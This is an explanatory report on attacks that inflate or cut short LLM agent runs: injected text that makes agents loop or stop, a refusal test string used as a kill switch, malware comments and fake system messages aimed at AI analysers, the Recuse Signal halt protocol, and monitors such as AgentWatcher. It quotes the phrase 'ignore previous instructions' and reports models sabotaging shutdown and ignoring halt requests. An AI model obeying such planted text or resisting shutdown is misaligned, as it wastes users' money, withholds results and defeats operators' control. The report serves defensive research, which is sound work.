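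Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, named the attack and measured it. They assume the attacker can write to at least one source the agent will read and knows roughly what kind of task the agent has. The attacker can't see the agent's instructions or watch the run, so they have to prepare the text beforehand. They aim only to waste steps, not to change the answer or steal data, so the user may get a correct result but a large bill.

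Related attacks have reportedly happened outside the laboratory. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), attackers have used prompt injection to make OpenClaw agents request large web pages repeatedly, which exhausted other people's usage quotas.

### Four ways to make a finished task look unfinished

Xu and colleagues wrote ten kinds of misleading text and grouped them into four families. They measured the effect as step amplification, which is the number of steps an agent takes under attack divided by the number it takes on the same task without the attack.

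| Family | How it would affect the pump run | Average step amplification |
|---|---|---|
| False progress (three kinds) | The agent takes an invented completion figure as a measure of its own work | 2.3 |
| Appeals to bias or authority (three kinds) | The agent treats a sentence on a web page as a rule from its operator, or as what experts normally do | 2.4 |
| Endless task structure (two kinds) | The agent checks the prices, then checks the checks | 2.1 |
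| Praise or scores (two kinds) | The agent keeps going to earn a better mark that nobody is awarding | 2.5 |

Of the ten, praise for the work so far had the largest average effect, 2.71, and circular prerequisites had the smallest, 1.99. These texts don't have to look like commands. For example, a supplier's page could praise careful buyers who compare widely, and a human reader would see ordinary marketing.

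### Tests on eight models

Xu and colleagues took 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. They ran each task five times with each of the ten kinds of text, for a total of 3,000 attacked runs per model. They simulated the tools, generating results to fit the task, so that broken links and blocked websites would not affect the step counts. The experiment therefore measures what happens once an agent has read the text, not how often an agent would come across it.

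In a further experiment, a program adapted the injected text to each model and task, revising it based on the agent's responses. The program had up to 20 rounds per task, with up to three attempts per round.

| Model | Fixed templates | Adapted text |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 |
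| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.57 |

For fixed templates, the most affected model in the paper's tables is GPT-4o-mini and the most resistant is GLM-5, but the paper's prose gives these as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. The figures here follow the tables.

A model's resistance to fixed templates poorly predicted its resistance to adapted text. Gemini 3 Pro had the third-lowest amplification with the templates but the highest with adapted text. Three of the templates shortened Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs to 89–94% of their normal length, though this may be chance.

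The adapted figures are for an attacker who gets feedback from the agent. Someone who plants a sentence on a web page gets none, unless they can test it on a copy of the same agent. But much of the effect can be achieved without such testing. Choosing the best template for each model gave an average of 2.61, and asking a language model to write a text for the task gave 2.55.

Xu and colleagues also report a peak of 25, but no combination of model and template averages more than 4.6.

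One of their examples shows why adapted text works better. The task was to find which two capitals in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are furthest apart, which normally took GPT-4o six steps. A template with a general demand for wider coverage added one step. A text that split the job into stages, using the task's own terms, led the agent to search six websites for a table of distances between the capitals. The agent took 24 steps and gave the same answer.

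A rule against repeated calls might not have stopped that run. The agent landed on one site's home page three times, with searches in between. A strict rule could have stopped it, but one that requires five identical calls in a row would not have.

Injected text had less effect on tasks with a checkable answer. Text claiming authority had an average amplification of 3.58 on technology questions but 1.68 on mathematics, where an agent can check its own result. Amplification from praise reached 3.71 on history questions and 1.68 on science. Each subject had only eight to ten tasks, and the effect was also fairly small on general-knowledge questions, so checkability may not fully explain the difference. If checkability does matter, the clerk's request for ten prices is safer than a request for every supplier that sells the pump, because the agent can check whether it has found ten.

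Xu and colleagues did not test any defences. They suggest a separate module could check progress against objective criteria before the run continues. Liu's evidence check is similar, but it runs only when the agent submits a certificate, and a poisoned agent may never submit one.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all eight of these. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested a text in the style of *LoopTrap* on two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. One task was to merge text files, and the other was to create a channel in a workplace chat and post a message there. Each task was run three times with background updates finished and three times with them still pending, with a limit of 40 steps.

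| Model | Merging files, amplification of tool calls | Channel and message, amplification of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.0 in both settings | 3.25 and 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.0 and 4.2 | 10.0 in both settings, at the cap |

Without the cap, Qwen's tenfold figure might have been higher. All 24 attacked runs still passed the task's checks, so someone who looked only at the results would not have noticed the attack.

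The test was small and favoured the attacker. Yu and colleagues delivered the text through a tool that the user's prompt told the agent to use, and they chose the kind of text after trial runs on Qwen. The test shows that the attack can still work on newer models, but not whether it works more or less often than on the older ones.

The main attack in *OverServe* needs no false statement. The attacker is a customer of a software company that charges a flat subscription and pays for its customers' use of the model. The customer supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether the staff directory has finished synchronising, then asks the agent to create a channel and make sure the synchronisation is complete before stopping. If other people keep changing the directory, the synchronisation will never be complete.

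In one set of runs, Qwen made 5 tool calls when no updates were arriving. When updates kept arriving, it made 40, the maximum allowed. It stopped by itself after 22 calls when the tool checked only the updates outstanding at the first query. A completion condition can thus keep an agent running if it covers updates that arrive during the run, and fixing the set of updates at the start lets the run end.

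An honest customer could write the same request, and an agent that waits as instructed isn't making an obvious mistake. The tool's reply includes the number of pending updates, so a loop detector that compares results might count a change in that number as progress.

### What a step cap changes

If a task normally takes *T* steps, the attack multiplies this by *A*, and the harness allows at most *L* steps, then the run takes:

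steps = min(*A* × *T*, *L*)

Here is the result for an 8-step task and for the 21-step pump run, both with a cap of 50:

| Amplification | 8-step task, no cap | 8-step task, cap of 50 | Pump run, no cap | Pump run, cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 (fixed templates, average) | 19 | 19 | 49 | 49 |
| 3.57 (adapted text, average) | 29 | 29 | 75 | 50 |
| 25 (peak) | 200 | 50 | 525 | 50 |

For the 8-step task, the 50-step cap has no effect unless an attack multiplies the number of steps by more than 6.25. The average adapted attack more than triples the steps, so the cap doesn't stop it. The cap cuts the 25-fold attack from 200 steps to 50, but the run is still more than six times as long as it should be.

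When the cap ends a run, the harness can detect only that the run was long, not whether the cause was an attack, a hard task or a dead website. The user may also lose the result. If the clerk's agent has collected ten prices and is still making needless checks at step 50, Anthropic's kit would return an error and no table. The cap would limit the bill, but the attacker would still have stopped the clerk from getting an answer.

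A tighter cap would expose more attacks, but it would also end more runs that aren't under attack. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, Claude Sonnet 5 took 10.6 steps on average and GPT-6 Astra took 26.1. This ratio of about 2.5, with no attack involved, is slightly larger than the average effect of the fixed templates. A cap of 20 steps would be nearly twice Sonnet 5's average but would end most of Astra's runs, which had a median of 27 steps.

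Repetition is also weak evidence of an attack. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found loops in 22% of GPT-5.5's runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of its runs on tasks of eleven or more. Some agents repeated an action to recheck a result they still had, and others to recover information lost when the harness shortened the conversation.

The comparison is easier when the same agent does the same job regularly, because a new task has no earlier runs to compare against. If the clerk's price check takes about 21 steps every week, a run of 49 stands out even though it is under the cap.

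### Attacks that need few steps

An attacker can also make each step use more computation, and a step counter shows little or none of that increase. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model use more reasoning tokens by injecting a decoy problem, which the model works through before it answers the real question.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, compared the decoy problem with an attack through a tool. Their malicious tool required the agent to make a series of calls, each with a long output, before it returned the correct result. On one set of tasks, the decoy problem raised Qwen3-32B's average output from 638 tokens to 8,743, and the tool raised it to 65,273. The tool could lengthen several replies in a row, while a decoy can lengthen only one, which in this test was limited to 16,384 tokens.

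The largest increase was 658-fold, from 87 to 57,255 tokens on Mistral Large. The ratio is so high partly because an 87-token run is very short. Zhou and colleagues allowed about six tool calls, so a cap of 50 steps would not have stopped the runs. Agents still completed most of the tasks, and other work on the same computers ran at about half its normal speed. The six target models are old, and the tests used a simulated agent environment.

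An attacker needs more access for this than for termination poisoning. *From Shield to Target* (2026) notes that controlling one of the agent's tools is a much stronger position than placing text in a page the agent fetches. An attacker can gain that control by publishing an add-on that people install. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) did this with an OpenClaw skill, a package of instructions that extends the agent. In tests with real billing, token use rose by a factor of 2 to 16 across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

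Padding a tool's results also raises the cost of every later step. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 read a three-page document and added about 400 useless tokens to each page. The model received 404 more tokens at its second call than in a run without the padding, 812 more at its third and 1,214 more at its fourth. It still read the same three pages and gave the right answer, so checking the step count or the answer would not have revealed the padding.

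In the larger set of 243 runs on older models, the most expensive attacked run cost $3.40, and the most expensive ordinary run with a known price cost $0.025. The ordinary runs had a different task, so the comparison is only rough. Few people would notice a single $3.40 charge, but a company that runs thousands of agents a day would notice the total.

A step count can miss much of an agent's work, because an agent that writes code can make many requests in a single step by putting them in a loop. In *OverServe*, an attack on Claude Sonnet 5 in the AppWorld benchmark raised the number of requests to the simulated apps from 29 to about 2,700. The agent was limited to 60 interactions, so each one must have contained about 45 or more requests on average.

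*Agents of Chaos* (2026) observed agents with access to email and files, and found that they readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Those processes might keep running even after the agent's own loop ended.

### Which limit catches which attack

| Attack | What it multiplies | Step limit | Token limit | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
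| Termination poisoning | Steps | Ends only runs that reach the cap | Ends only runs that reach the cap | Ends only runs that reach the cap |
| Decoy reasoning problem | Reasoning tokens in one reply | Misses it | Works if it also covers each single reply | Acts after the expensive reply |
| Long chain of costly tool calls | Output tokens over a few steps | Usually misses it | Works | Works |
| Padded tool results | Input tokens at every later step | Usually misses it | Works if it counts input | Works |
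| Loop of requests inside one step | Requests to other services | Misses it | Can miss it | Works only if it includes those services' charges |

A limit works here in the sense that it caps the cost. Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and on tool calls against their malicious tool. The attack still succeeded in most runs for most models, because it used up the budget the limit allowed.

A token limit can also stop an agent at a different point than a spending limit would. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the *LoopTrap*-style text multiplied total tokens by a median of 2.9 when no updates were pending and 5.0 when they were. When repeated text is counted only once, the estimated factor is 1.3 in both cases. If a provider charges much less for text it has already processed, the bill may rise far less than the token count.

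Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against four limits to see which triggered first. The limits covered the size of the conversation, its growth from one model call to the next, the number of tool calls and the cost. Together they stopped all 41 attacks, and the growth limit usually triggered first. Without it, the other limits stopped most kinds of attack at the fourth to sixth call instead of the second. An attacker who knows the growth threshold can stay below it, but the other limits ended the attacks of this kind that Zhang and colleagues constructed.

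The same limits differed greatly in how often they stopped honest work:

| Limit | Honest runs it stopped |
|---|---|
| Growth of the conversation | 2 of 1,050 |
| Five tool-using steps in a row | 60 of 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps |
| $0.10 per run, on the same workflows | 7 of 60 |
| $0.10 per run, on another set of tasks | 9 of 24, each with nine of ten milestones done |

The limit of five tool-using steps would end the pump run after two suppliers. The growth limit looks much better, but these attacks inflated the conversation quickly. Termination poisoning can add steps of ordinary size, which a growth limit would not detect.

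A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped every kind of attack in the replay, with no false alarms in the 1,050 honest runs. It let through about 26% of each attack, compared with 5% for a version of the growth limit. The ceiling may be good enough for tasks that never need that many tokens.

A budget can also be divided among the parts of a task. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which trusted code divides the task into subtasks beforehand and gives each one a single token allowance, which retries don't renew. The same code checks trusted records to determine whether a subtask is complete, without relying on the agent's judgement. In the pump run, a page that kept the agent busy with supplier 4 could use up supplier 4's allowance and a limited shared reserve for recovery, but not the other suppliers' allowances. The design requires knowing the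 subtasks in advance and having a source other than the supplier's page to confirm that each one is complete.

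## Can text that an agent reads make it stop?

A supplier that can keep the clerk's agent running can also try to stop it early. Supplier 4 could write on its page that the remaining suppliers have closed, or add text that imitates an error message from the agent's own harness. If the agent accepts either one, the clerk gets at most four prices instead of ten.

Some stop messages are legitimate. The owner of a server may not want automated visitors, and a company may need to interrupt an agent that is damaging its systems. These requests often reach the model as text in a tool result, just as an attack would, and the model can't verify who sent them. A model that ignores all such text resists attacks but also ignores legitimate requests to stop.

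### A test string that made Claude refuse

Anthropic runs classifiers that can cut off a Claude model's response when they detect a possible breach of its usage policies. The API, through which a harness calls the model, then returns the stop reason "refusal". Developers have to write code to handle this case and test it, so the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included a long fixed string that produces a refusal when sent as a prompt.

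Most refusals are hard to predict because they depend on the policy and the context. The test string has no meaning to interpret, and Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes it as a deterministic trigger. In effect, it was a rule-based stop in Anthropic's service rather than in the harness, and anyone who could get text into the prompt could set it off.

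Olejnik's example is an automated review of documents or source code, which could fail like this:

1. The harness puts a submitted file into the prompt and asks the model which checks to run.
2. The file contains the string in a comment, a footer or a pasted log.
3. The API returns a refusal before the model has chosen a check.
4. The harness has no tool calls to execute, so it collects no evidence.
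5. The run ends without a single complaint about the file.

If the harness counts a run that finishes without reporting a problem as a pass, the file passes without having been examined. Olejnik recommends recording the result as "assessment incomplete" and retrying with a method that doesn't depend on the same model call.

Developers can still make this mistake with ordinary refusals. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. In a batch of requests, the API returns a refused one as a "succeeded" result. If a company sends 200 files for review in a batch and the API refuses three, a report that counts succeeded results will show 200 reviewed files. To catch the refusals, the harness has to check the stop reason of each result.

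### One page, many failed runs

Anthropic tells developers to remove or rewrite the refused part of a conversation, because otherwise the model keeps refusing. If supplier 4's page had contained the string, the clerk's agent would have stopped with three prices, and restarting it from the saved conversation would have failed immediately.

*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) reports a similar case, in which someone put the string on the talk page of an agent with a Wikipedia account, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched that page, the session ended without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, so the problem appeared to be the agent's behaviour rather than a page it had read. Its operator first removed the Wikipedia task, but the failures continued, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The fix was to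 replace the string before it reached the model and clear the stored history that already contained it.

The agent wrote this account, so some details may be inaccurate, but the mechanism matches Anthropic's documentation. The attacker only needed to be able to edit a talk page, which anyone with a Wikipedia account can do.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) reports that leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware also included the string, to stop Claude Code from analysing the program. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* points out that users of a shared service could also disrupt their own sessions on purpose, for example to stop a bot that enforces the rules.

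The string probably no longer works. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026. That month's version of Anthropic's guide, *Streaming refusals*, no longer includes the string, which is consistent with Frichette's report but doesn't prove that the API now ignores it. A second published test string, for a different feature, had already been unreliable in Frichette's limited tests.

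Termination words such as CAMEL_TASK_DONE are public too, so they carry the same risk in any framework that searches tool results for them.

### Provoking a refusal without the string

An attacker can still try to provoke an ordinary refusal by writing about a subject that models decline to discuss. In *GuardBreaker* (2026), the security company ESET reports finding this in a script that a Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs a loader, a program that brings in further malware. The group added a comment to the script that asks for help building a nuclear weapon. Comments have no effect when a program runs, but a model asked to inspect the file might refuse and stop before it reaches the malicious code.

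Such a refusal is less certain than one triggered by the test string, and depends partly on how the harness presents the file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a similar comment at the top of a spyware file. The danger is greatest when a scanner gives the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted data. Conventional checks that search for known patterns or watch what the program does still work, since they don't interpret the comment. If the harness runs those checks even after a refusal, the attacker gains much less.

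ESET also describes a JavaScript package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A token limit protects the budget, but it can also let whoever wrote the file end the analysis early by making the file long. A scan that stops at its token limit is as incomplete as one that ends in a refusal.

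Other malware contains text meant to convince the model that there is nothing to do. One script, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, opens with a comment telling AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no such code. If a model accepted the comment, the result would be a premature completion, with a dangerous file reported as harmless.

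Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that the same comment appeared word for word in nine more scripts over 15 months, from at least four actors. This reuse doesn't show that the comment works well, since copying it takes no effort. In tests by Cisco Talos, the security research group where Fetterman works, the best techniques of this general kind steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Typical techniques presumably did worse. The 35% also isn't a rate of halts, because a false verdict of "harmless" would suit the attacker as well as an abandoned analysis would.

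A comment meant to stop one scanner can give the file away to another. It can influence a model only if the model can read it, and ordinary code can search the same text. Fetterman's group looks for such language and treats it as a sign of malware.

### Fake errors and exhausted quotas

An agent may also stop because a false message indicates that it can't continue. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found 38 fake system messages in a malicious program for Apple computers. The team links the program to North Korean activity with high confidence. The messages report an expired access token, a lack of memory, a full disk and operations that keep failing. The markers around them imitate those that an analyst's harness might use to separate instructions from untrusted data.

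If the trick works, the model treats part of the malware as a report from its own harness and abandons the analysis. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and gives no success rate, so the messages show the attackers' intent but not how often the trick works.

A supplier could do the same to the clerk's agent by adding a line to its own page saying that the search quota has run out. The fake message is plausible because stopping would be the right response to a real one. An agent with standing permission to give up might be easier to persuade, since that permission alone made some models give up too early in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

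The agent can test some of these claims with little effort. If the quota has run out, one more search will fail. If a page claims that supplier 5 has closed, the agent can open supplier 5's site. The harness can often check such claims without the model, because it makes the tool calls and receives the real errors. But no search or website can confirm that the clerk no longer wants the table, so the agent would have to ask the clerk.

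*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a monitoring model explicit rules for recognising injected text. One rule covers claims that the system isn't working and needs fixing, and another covers text posing as a system message that doesn't belong in the context. The fake quota line would fall under at least the second rule. But for agents that use tools, a further rule treats content from a source named in the task as harmless. The clerk named supplier 4's website, so this rule gives the monitor a reason to accept the line. The tests on agent benchmarks mainly measure whether an attacker can make the agent perform another task, not whether a fake failure makes it give up.

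### Websites that try to turn agents away

Website owners can defend their sites with the same methods that malware authors use. AutoGuard, a system by Lee and Park (2025), places defensive prompts in a page's underlying code. According to *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), these prompts are meant to trigger the safety mechanisms of malicious web agents. GuardBreaker also relies on a model declining to continue because of something it has read.

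Some scripts on public websites may contain similar deterrents. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, October 2026) describes a crawl of 10,000 websites in search of fingerprinting scripts, which recognise visitors by small differences in how their browsers draw graphics. One script contained a function named as if it calculated a lethal dose of ricin for a water supply. A likely purpose of the name is to make AI tools refuse to analyse the script, but it might not affect an agent that reads only the visible page.

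A less hostile method is to ask agents to stay out, as many websites do with a file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and Munirathinam cites an index of 30 AI agents, only six of which had documentation saying that their crawlers follow the file. The file is designed for programs that collect pages in bulk, and it can't interrupt an agent that already has valid login details and is halfway through a task.

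### The Recuse Signal

Munirathinam's Recuse Signal is meant to fill that gap. A server sends a line in a fixed format, which begins with the word RECUSE and a version number, followed by an explanation in ordinary language. The line contains one of four directives:

| Directive | When the server sends it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| deny | Before the agent starts | Withdraw and report the notice to its operator |
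| throttle | Before the agent starts | Continue cautiously and at a lower rate |
| warn | Before the agent starts | Acknowledge the notice and continue |
| halt | During the task | Issue no further commands, report what it has done and return control |

Optional fields give the reason, the scope, a contact and an identification number for later audits. An agent should treat an unknown directive as "deny". Under the rules for "halt", an agent may not continue just because its work is unfinished, except to do the minimum needed to leave things in a safe state.

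In the first experiment, agents had to connect to a server by SSH, a way of running commands on a remote computer, and report how much disk space was free. The login details worked, and the command could not damage anything. The only obstacle was a notice, shown when the agent connected, telling automated agents to leave. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five runs with the notice and completed the task in all five runs without it. Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs with the notice.

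Munirathinam then added a system prompt stating that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. If the owner had given permission, GPT-4o was right to proceed and the others made false halts. Claude Code reasoned that the server was the authoritative source on who could use it. Munirathinam sees an advantage in this, because an attacker can't get past the server's policy just by claiming to have permission. But a model that ranks a server's text above its operator's instructions gives more power to anyone who controls the server.

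### Requests not to start

A later experiment used five models, with 20 runs of each for each directive. These are the results for "deny":

| Model | Runs in which the agent withdrew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 in which it registered the notice |

The first four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs (82.5%). Llama mostly produced broken output and never connected, so its result is little evidence of whether it would obey.

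None of the agents withdrew in the 176 runs where they registered a "throttle" or "warn" notice, so they were reacting to more than the word RECUSE. But these milder directives had no measurable benefit. Agents ran about as many commands under "throttle" as without a notice, and in 100 runs with "warn" none mentioned the warning to the operator. A server owner who only wants agents to slow down would have to limit their requests in code.

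An agent also has to see the notice. SSH shows it in an interactive session, but a program that sends a single command may not display it. The experiment's rates apply only to agents whose tools pass the notice on to them.

### Requests to stop halfway

To test "halt", Munirathinam asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to check the health of a server. The agent had to report disk use, memory, running time and the busiest processes, which typically took four commands. After the first or second command, the halt appeared either at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it, or in a separate message in the conversation.

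| Where the halt appeared | Runs | Agent mentioned the halt | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the output of a command | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |

None of the 40 runs stopped. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, enough to finish the job. When the halt message was in the command output, they used the figures they needed and never mentioned it. When it was a separate, more prominent message, they typically finished the check, wrote the summary and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop.

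In the same set-up, with the halt in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (95% confidence interval 56% to 94%). It completed all ten runs that contained no halt, so a general tendency to finish early does not explain the stops. GPT-4o-mini, tested again for comparison, stopped in none of 20 runs.

Munirathinam concludes that agents cooperate less during a task than before it. That fits the two OpenAI models, which usually obeyed "deny" and never obeyed "halt". Gemini, however, obeyed "halt" more often (80% of runs) than "deny" (55%). With 20 runs each, that difference could be chance, but it doesn't support a general rule that agents are harder to stop once they have started. The two tests also used different tasks.

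In this test, an agent that ran one more command counted as not having stopped, even if it was winding down. The remaining commands only read information, so finishing them did little harm. A model might respond differently if the next command deleted files. Longer tasks could also change the results in either direction. All the models in these SSH tests are now old.

An agent can also resist a shutdown that comes from its own environment. Munirathinam cites Schlatter and colleagues (2025), who warned models during a task that their environment would shut down before they could finish. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to allow it, in up to 97% of runs in some conditions. So even if a model knew who had sent a stop message, it might not obey.

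### Ending the loop in code

The last experiment tested taking the decision to stop away from the model. Munirathinam added an interceptor to the harness, which searches every tool result for the halt signal and ends the loop before the next model call if it finds one. Six models each worked on a task with simulated tools in 40 runs, 20 using the interceptor and 20 relying on the model to cooperate.

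| What had to stop the run | Runs stopped | Tool actions after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 28 of 120 (23%) | 195 |
| The interceptor | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs. The other five models stopped in only 8 of 100 runs combined, and none of them stopped more than five times, so the overall average of 23% describes no model well. Those five included Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the study. Ignoring a halt in a tool result is therefore not limited to the old OpenAI models, although one simulated task isn't enough to tell how common it is.

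The code was written to produce the 120 out of 120 result, as Munirathinam acknowledges. The result confirms that the interceptor worked with tool calls from six real models, including several calls made at once, but it doesn't measure behaviour that might vary between runs.

The interceptor also never fired in 60 runs without a halt. Because code gives the same answer for the same text, the strength of this evidence depends on how varied the tool results were, not on the number of runs. A loose match can produce false positives, as happened in an early version of Munirathinam's own analysis. It searched for words including "recuse" to find agents that had acknowledged the halt. The test account was called "recuse-demo", so the word could appear in a list of running processes without any halt, and the search wrongly counted one of the 20 control runs. A harness that used "recuse" as a termination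 word could have ended that run by accident.

### What would the interceptor do with a forged signal?

As Munirathinam describes it, the interceptor would end the run if the signal appeared in a tool result, without checking who put it there. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could send the signal to manipulate an agent, and therefore calls it a cooperative signal rather than a security control. None of the experiments tested a forged signal. The optional fields would not expose a forgery, because an attacker can copy a reason, a contact and an identification number as easily as the rest of the line.

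The perfect score also means that anyone who could put a valid halt signal into a tool result could stop these agents as reliably as the refusal string once stopped Claude. It could happen by accident too. If the clerk asked the agent to research the Recuse Signal, the run might end as soon as the agent opened a page containing an example halt signal.

Leaving the decision to the model doesn't solve the problem. Gemini's 80% looks like good cooperation if the halt is real but a serious weakness if it is forged, and the text may be identical in both cases. Munirathinam suggests that agent frameworks could present these signals to the model as instructions, so that it notices them. For malware analysis, however, Fetterman and SentinelLABS advise never treating text inside a file as an instruction. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a genuine halt in a tool result could count as an injection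 because it resembles a system message.

The harness can tell where each part of a server's reply came from, which the text alone doesn't show. A website can send the Recuse Signal in a response header, which is separate from the page. Someone who posts a product review normally can't write to that header. An interceptor that read only the header would ignore a forged halt in a review, though it would still obey a malicious site owner. A digital signature would give stronger proof. The sender would create it with a secret key, and the harness would check it against a list of keys the operator trusts. Munirathinam's list of fields for the signal doesn't include a signature.

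Proving who sent a stop request does not establish what that sender may stop. Supplier 4 can reasonably tell an agent to leave its website, but it has no right to end the clerk's research on the other nine suppliers. The interceptor ends the whole loop, so even a genuine request from supplier 4 would leave the clerk without the last six prices. A harness could instead block further requests to that one site and let the agent continue, with a note in the table about the missing price.

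The clerk's employer has the right to end the whole run and can do so without sending the model a message. It can stop the process, cancel the agent's login details or cut its network connection. Munirathinam treats these measures as the last resort when an agent ignores a request. They work whether or not the model cooperates, and text on a supplier's page can't imitate them.

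## How well do checks that halt a run on suspicious content work?

The Recuse Signal has a public format, so an interceptor can look for an exact match. Most dangerous text and actions have no fixed format, so a tripwire has to rely on other signs to end the run. A harness can use pattern filters, use a model to detect danger, or tell the agent to quit when a task looks unsafe.

| Kind of tripwire | What it reads | Cost per step | Typical errors |
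|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Fetched text, or the names and arguments of tool calls | Almost nothing | Misses other wordings and fires on innocent quotations |
| Detector or judge model | Some mix of the user's request, fetched text and the agent's next action | At least one extra model call | Misjudges intent, sometimes because of misleading text |
| The agent's own decision to quit | The whole conversation | A few more sentences of instructions | Quits safe tasks, or notices a risk and carries on |

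### Patterns in text and in tool calls

A pattern filter might end a run when a page contains the words "ignore previous instructions". Suppose supplier 7 sells internet-connected pumps and publishes a security notice that quotes this phrase as an example of an attack. The filter would end the clerk's run at the notice but miss a real injection worded differently. *From Shield to Target* describes such rules as fast and predictable but unable to reason about whether an action is safe in context.

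A filter can check the agent's tool calls instead. The clerk's agent only needs to search and open pages, so a rule could halt the run at any call to a payment tool. Rewording a page wouldn't change what the rule matches, because it applies only to tool calls.

A check on a tool call works only if the call shows what it will do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a command might add up a column of prices or delete a folder. Blocking every such command would be just as crude, because it would stop both.

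### How AgentWatcher reaches a verdict

A model can distinguish a quotation from a command, at least some of the time. AgentWatcher, whose rules against fake system messages came up earlier, narrows down what the model has to read. Wang and colleagues designed it to work like this:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the user's task, the text the agent has fetched and the agent's next action.
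2. Code gives each fetched token a score, *v*, for its influence on the action. The score is the average attention weight between that token and the tokens of the action. (Attention weights are numbers inside the model that set how much one token affects another.)
3. Code slides a window of ten tokens along the text and finds the place with the highest average score.
4. It keeps that window with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, then repeats the search until it has three separate passages.
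5. A second small model, the monitor, receives these passages, a summary of the task, the action and a list of written rules. It gives a short reason and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it also copies out the injected text.

The score for a window that starts at token *i* is:

*S*(*i*) = (*v*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *v*ᵢ₊₉) / 10

Single tokens are a noisy guide because models tend to concentrate a passage's information in a few of them, such as full stops. Keeping the surrounding text makes the monitor more likely to receive the whole injection. The three passages total at most 630 tokens, however many pages the agent has read.

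The monitor has ten general rules, covering problems such as requests for work beyond the task and attempts to extract secrets. For agents with tools, extra rules list exceptions, one of which allows any instruction that leads to a tool call the task needs. Without this exception, the monitor might flag a supplier's page because it contains an instruction to click through to the price list. But a page that keeps the clerk's agent busy also leads to ordinary searches, which could look necessary, and the tests don't cover that case.

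### What AgentWatcher catches and what it costs

Wang and colleagues compared AgentWatcher with other detectors on AgentDojo, where agents use tools for jobs such as banking, and on WASP, where they use websites. AgentDojo has two attack figures because they tested two kinds of attack on it.

| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | WASP: correct actions without attacks | WASP: attacks that succeeded |
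|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% and 22% | 99% | 31% |
| PromptGuard | 40% | 13% and 13% | 99% | 26% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6% and 8% | 8% | 13% |
| DataSentinel | 70% | 14% and 13% | 42% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 73% | 7% and 5% | 99% | 4% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 1% and 0% | 99% | 2% |

The detector PIGuard barely affected legitimate tasks on AgentDojo but prevented nearly all of them from being completed on WASP. A detector's performance on one kind of text is therefore a poor predictor of its false alarms on another.

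The paper gives no false-alarm rate for AgentWatcher, only the loss of completed tasks. In the table, that loss is 2 of every 73 successes, or about 3%. This excludes false alarms in runs that would have failed anyway. With only 200 test cases, a two-point drop could be noise, but the loss is probably real because completion fell by one to four points for all seven models that Wang and colleagues tried as the working agent.

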